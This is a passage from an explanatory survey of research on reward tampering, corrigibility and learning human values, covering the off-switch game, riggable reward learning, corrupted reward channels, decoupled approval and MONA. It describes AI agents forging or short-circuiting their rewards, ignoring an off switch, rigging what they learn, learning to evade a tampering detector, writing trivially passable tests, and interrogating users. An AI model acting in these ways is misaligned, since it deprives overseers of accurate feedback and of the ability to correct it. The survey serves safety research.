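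The designer does not have to list the ways of tampering and forbid them one by one, which is a big advantage. But she has to make the two predictions agree whenever the reward channel is working correctly, so she needs some situations in which she is sure that it is. Two such situations were enough in the toy test, which had ten possible utility functions. The theory is also limited to an agent that takes one action and receives one reward.

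### Learning from a person who can teach

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot both want to maximise the human's reward, but the robot receives no reward signal. The reward depends on a quantity θ (theta) that only the human knows. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value of θ and updates these probabilities as it watches what the human does. If she wants coffee, the robot wants her to have coffee rather than wanting coffee for itself.

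In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers someone's goals by assuming that the person acts as efficiently as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when a robot is learning from a person, she can generally do better by acting differently. In their example, she makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

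Suppose θ is 0.51, and the robot initially considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If she works as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.02. The robot learns only that θ is above 0.5, guesses 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each and the robot understands that she has no strong preference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 in her turn to gain 4.1 in the robot's.

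This robot has no reward signal to seize, but it still depends on a channel, now made up of the person's actions and the robot's view of them. A related model, the off-switch game, concerns whether the robot would let a person stop it. Rohin Shah describes it in a newsletter about *Human Compatible*, a book in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues for building machines on these principles. The robot can act, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or wait and let a person decide.

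Suppose the robot estimates that an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting is worth −2 on average, but waiting for approval from someone who always decides correctly is worth 6, so the robot waits. If it were certain the action was worth 10, but expected people to stop it by mistake 10% of the time, waiting would be worth only 9, so it would act without asking.

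The robot therefore defers to people only while it thinks they know something it does not. Shah discusses two objections. Ryan Carey pointed out that a robot with false beliefs about the reward may ignore the off switch, which people need most when everything else has failed. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an agent that has learned all it can will behave as if it had a fixed objective. Shah replies that this does no harm if the agent's beliefs are right, because by then it would know, for example, that people do not want to die. Russell answers that the agent should never give any hypothesis about values a probability of zero. Shah thinks this could work in principle but might take too much computation.

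### Learning that the agent cannot influence

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, studied agents that learn a reward function while acting on it and can influence what they learn. In their example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as a goal. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor only 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the goal by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning "riggable".

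A child who rigs the answer may accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 available after asking the father, even though asking her makes the child worse off by the standards of both careers. Armstrong and colleagues proved that every riggable learning process can lead to such losses if its reward functions are suitably relabeled.

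An agent that cannot change the average result of its learning can still manipulate what it learns. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in chess, and its goal is for that side to win. Before the toss, the agent can swap the goals, so that it gets the reward if its opponent wins. White winning and Black winning each still have a 50% chance of being the goal, so the average is the same. But the agent will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

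Armstrong and colleagues therefore proposed a stricter condition. Learning is "uninfluenceable" if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent cannot change:

P(reward function | history) = sum over worlds of P(reward function | world) × P(world | history).

The agent can learn from its actions which world it is in, but it cannot change which reward function belongs to that world. The child's learning meets this condition if the parents always agree, because asking either one only reveals an existing answer.

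They also found a way to make any learning process uninfluenceable. Suppose an agent is told to maximise the reward that someone will write on a note and put in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent could write the note itself, but it would gain nothing from doing so if it instead had to maximise the reward that people would have written if they had never switched it on. More generally, designers choose a harmless policy, and the agent works out what people would have said if it had followed that policy. For example, the cleaning robot could try to score well under the ratings rule that its owner would have settled on if the robot had spent the week in a cupboard.

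Armstrong and colleagues tested this on a small grid with money, a stethoscope and two parents. Each step lowers the reward by 0.1. The harmless policy is to walk to the mother, so her answer counts as correct.

| Answers the parents would give | What the ordinary learner does | What it expects | True result | True result for the counterfactual learner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asks the mother, although it knows her answer | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
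| Both "doctor" | Avoids asking and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father, who is closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

The second row is the most worrying. The ordinary learner can predict its parents' answer, but as long as it doesn't ask, it can keep assigning the easier goal a probability of 50%.

Everitt and colleagues worked out what agents with uninfluenceable learning would do in the grid where a user can correct a mistaken reward for rocks. One kind treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward. If it knows she is trustworthy, it goes to her as soon as possible and then gathers diamonds. It would not learn from a source it considered untrustworthy. Unlike the agent that ignored later changes to its reward, it seeks the correction even if she is not already on its route.

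The other kind of agent considers what would have happened if it had followed a harmless policy of walking to the user and staying there. Once it has learned how she makes corrections, it can predict that this policy would have led to a reward for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. It has no reason to step on the tiles that flip its settings, because doing so does not affect what she would have said.

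This protection also makes the agent harder to correct. If the user changes her mind because of something the agent did, the agent may ignore her, since she would not have changed her mind under the harmless policy. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process people can modify while the agent runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers must settle a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise: the agent plans as if its learning process will never change, so it has no reason to stop people from replacing that process.

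### When the evidence is corrupt

The robot that forges a thumbs-up knows that it did so, but an agent may also receive false rewards without knowing it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot that steps into the shower, short-circuits its reward sensor and gets the maximum reward. The robot may suspect a fault, but the reward could also be correct, in which case the shower is where it should be.

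They measured an agent's failure by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy would. They first proved that if nothing limits how observed and true rewards might differ, the agent's worst-case regret is at least half of the highest possible, whatever it does. For example, if the robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, the reward for cakes might be the false one.

This is unsurprising, because the observed reward then gives no information about the true reward. The next theorem is more troubling for treating reward as evidence. It assumes that the number of corrupt states is limited, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that many states have high true reward. Even so, the agent's average regret per step can be as high as 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states and rewards range from 0 to 1. With 100 states, that is 0.99. The result applies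 both to a reward maximiser and to an agent that uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward.

The evidence-using agent fails because its only information about the shower comes from a sensor in the shower. Suppose there are two states, A and B, at most one of which is corrupt, and the agent observes a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B. The true rewards could be 0 and 1, but they could also both be 0 if B is corrupt, or both 1 if A is. If the agent can also learn about each state's reward from the other state, and it gets the same two numbers in both places, those numbers must be correct, because they could be wrong only if both states were corrupt.

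A further theorem generalises this. Suppose at most q states are corrupt, and the agent can learn each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. The average regret of the evidence-using agent then falls to zero over time. If q = 3, for example, reports from seven different states are enough, because at least four must be correct. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. The robot could get it by asking someone in the kitchen about the shower, or by having people evaluate its behaviour carefully back in the laboratory.

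Learning from human actions does not fully solve the problem, because a person's current actions mostly reveal the value of places she can reach from where she is. In one constructed version of the cooperative game, the robot always misreads the person's action in one of two places. Its observations there fit equally well with her liking the place and with the robot misreading her. If the robot considers misreading her less likely than reading her correctly, it stays there forever, which is the worst possible outcome for her.

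An agent that can't cross-check its rewards can limit the damage by choosing at random among many states with high observed rewards. If only 0.1% of states are corrupt, and high true rewards are common, this keeps the average regret to about 0.06. In a small experiment, a standard learning algorithm got an average observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of only 0.01. The randomising agents observed about the same reward but got true rewards of 0.67 to 0.77.

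### Feedback on actions the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turned decoupled feedback into a training method. At each step, the agent's policy produces two actions independently. The agent carries out one and asks a supervisor how much she approves of the other. Training uses only her answer.

Suppose the supervisor gives cleaning a score of 1 and tampering a score of 0, and tampering adds 10 to the next score. In ordinary training, tampering earns 10 and cleaning earns 1. If the agent instead uses the new method and tampers half the time, questions about cleaning get an average score of 1 + 5 = 6, and questions about tampering get 0 + 5 = 5. Tampering raises both averages by 5, so training still favours cleaning.

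They tested the method in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. Its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (two algorithms) | 18% and 26% | 13.4 and 9.5 |
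| Decoupled approval (the same two algorithms) | 6% and 12% | 13.7 and 11.9 |
| Learning from true rewards that the agent cannot corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Approval made a large difference even without decoupling. Since the supervisor's score already covers an action's long-term effects, the agent can choose each action for its immediate score and has no reason to seek chances to tamper later. Without decoupling, though, the agent still threw the blocks around when it came across them. The detector worked well until the agent trained against it and learned to avoid detection by moving each block a little at a time.

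The method's guarantee requires tampering to change every score by the same amount. An agent that rewrote the channel to reward only tampering would break this assumption. The supervisor also has to know which actions will turn out well. In the experiments, the supervisor was a program that had trained on the true rewards. A real supervisor would have to predict this herself and could get it wrong.

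Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method, MONA, on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. MONA rewards each step immediately, based partly on an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later, and never lets later rewards reinforce earlier steps. In one experiment, the model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it received less of the measured reward but wrote better code, as measured by tests it had not written.

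MONA does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as flattering a user, and the model still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about an action's effects. MONA could also lose good strategies that the overseer does not understand. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for early 2025 systems because they thought the risks were still too limited to justify that loss.

### Why behaviour alone does not reveal values

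An agent with perfect access to everything a person does would still need to know how her actions relate to her values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person as two parts: a reward function, which says what she wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions. An observer sees only the actions. Suppose a woman orders tea every morning. At least three explanations fit:

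- She likes tea and chooses what she likes.
- She hates tea and always chooses what she hates.
- She has no preference and orders tea automatically.

Watching her for longer would not help, because all three explanations predict the same orders. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that every reward function fits any behaviour when combined with a suitable planner.

Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it, and found that this does not help. A program that describes someone who pursues her values needs only two extra minus signs to describe someone who pursues the opposite. The explanation that she has no preferences is among the simplest, because it only has to describe her behaviour.

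They also argued, without proving it, that any sensible explanation is longer, since it has to specify every human bias and its strength. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods. A full account of people's values would have to include the size of this effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

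People constantly work out what others want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what counts as a reasonable preference or an obvious mistake, and that an AI would need some of these too. Even a few such assumptions may help a lot. The usual formula for training reward models assumes that people tend to choose the option they value more, which rules out the explanation that a woman orders tea because she hates it.

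A rating is also behaviour, so the same problem applies to the robot and its owner. The designer supplied the 80% in the example with the papers. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn this figure from its own data, because it never observes the intended reward. The designer could assume that people choose roughly in line with their values, but that assumption does not hold for ratings the agent has already influenced.

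Suppose the robot discovers that its owner gives a thumbs-up to almost anything in dim light. If the designer did not account for lighting, the robot will still treat each of these ratings as 80% reliable. Ten thumbs-ups in a row multiply the odds by 4¹⁰, or about a million, so the robot becomes almost certain of something it has no evidence for. It could also dim the lights itself and become almost certain that its owner wants whichever goal is easiest.

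Both failings in Armstrong's diagnosis therefore recur in the designer's model of ratings. She has to predict how the robot could influence the ratings and, if it can change its owner's tastes, know which of the resulting ratings still reflect the owner's values. A counterfactual reward avoids part of this problem, because the agent can learn from experience how ratings arise and then predict what they would be under the harmless policy. But the designer still has to choose a policy that is harmless, and the predicted ratings will contain any mistakes the owner would have made without the robot's influence.

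### Agents that want information

An agent that learns from people has a reason to get as much information from them as it can. One rating gives the robot an 80% chance of serving the right goal, and three give it about 90%. More ratings would raise the chance slightly, so a robot that valued only the papers and not its owner's time would keep asking. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent might forcefully interrogate a user about her preferences. In the cooperative game, the human's reward should include her dislike of being interrogated, but the robot has to know about it before it starts.

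*AssistanceZero* (2025) argues that training a language model on human ratings to produce a highly rated single reply discourages it from asking questions or staying uncertain about what a user wants. The paper trains an assistant through a version of the cooperative game, in which it helps a person in Minecraft build a structure without being told what it should look like. This requires a model of how people respond to the assistant. Solving such games exactly usually takes too much computation, but *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class in which a person's first action can reveal the goal if both players reason about how the other will interpret it.

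*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applies the game to language models. Its assistant, REVOIR, lists several things the user might mean and gives each a weight. It then simulates answers to a possible question, estimates how much they would improve its work, and subtracts the burden on the user. It asks the question only if asking comes out better than acting immediately.

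On household planning tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did better than an assistant that always asked. In a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often inferred that asking first had no benefit. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions when they reasoned more.

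These results show that uncertainty about a user's goal can make a language model more helpful without making it ask too many questions. The experiments did not test whether the model would tamper with a reward channel, because it had no way to forge the users' answers. The users were simulated by language models. REVOIR uses a language model to infer what a user means, simulate her answers and score the outcome, so its assumptions about how her words relate to her wishes come from that model's training.
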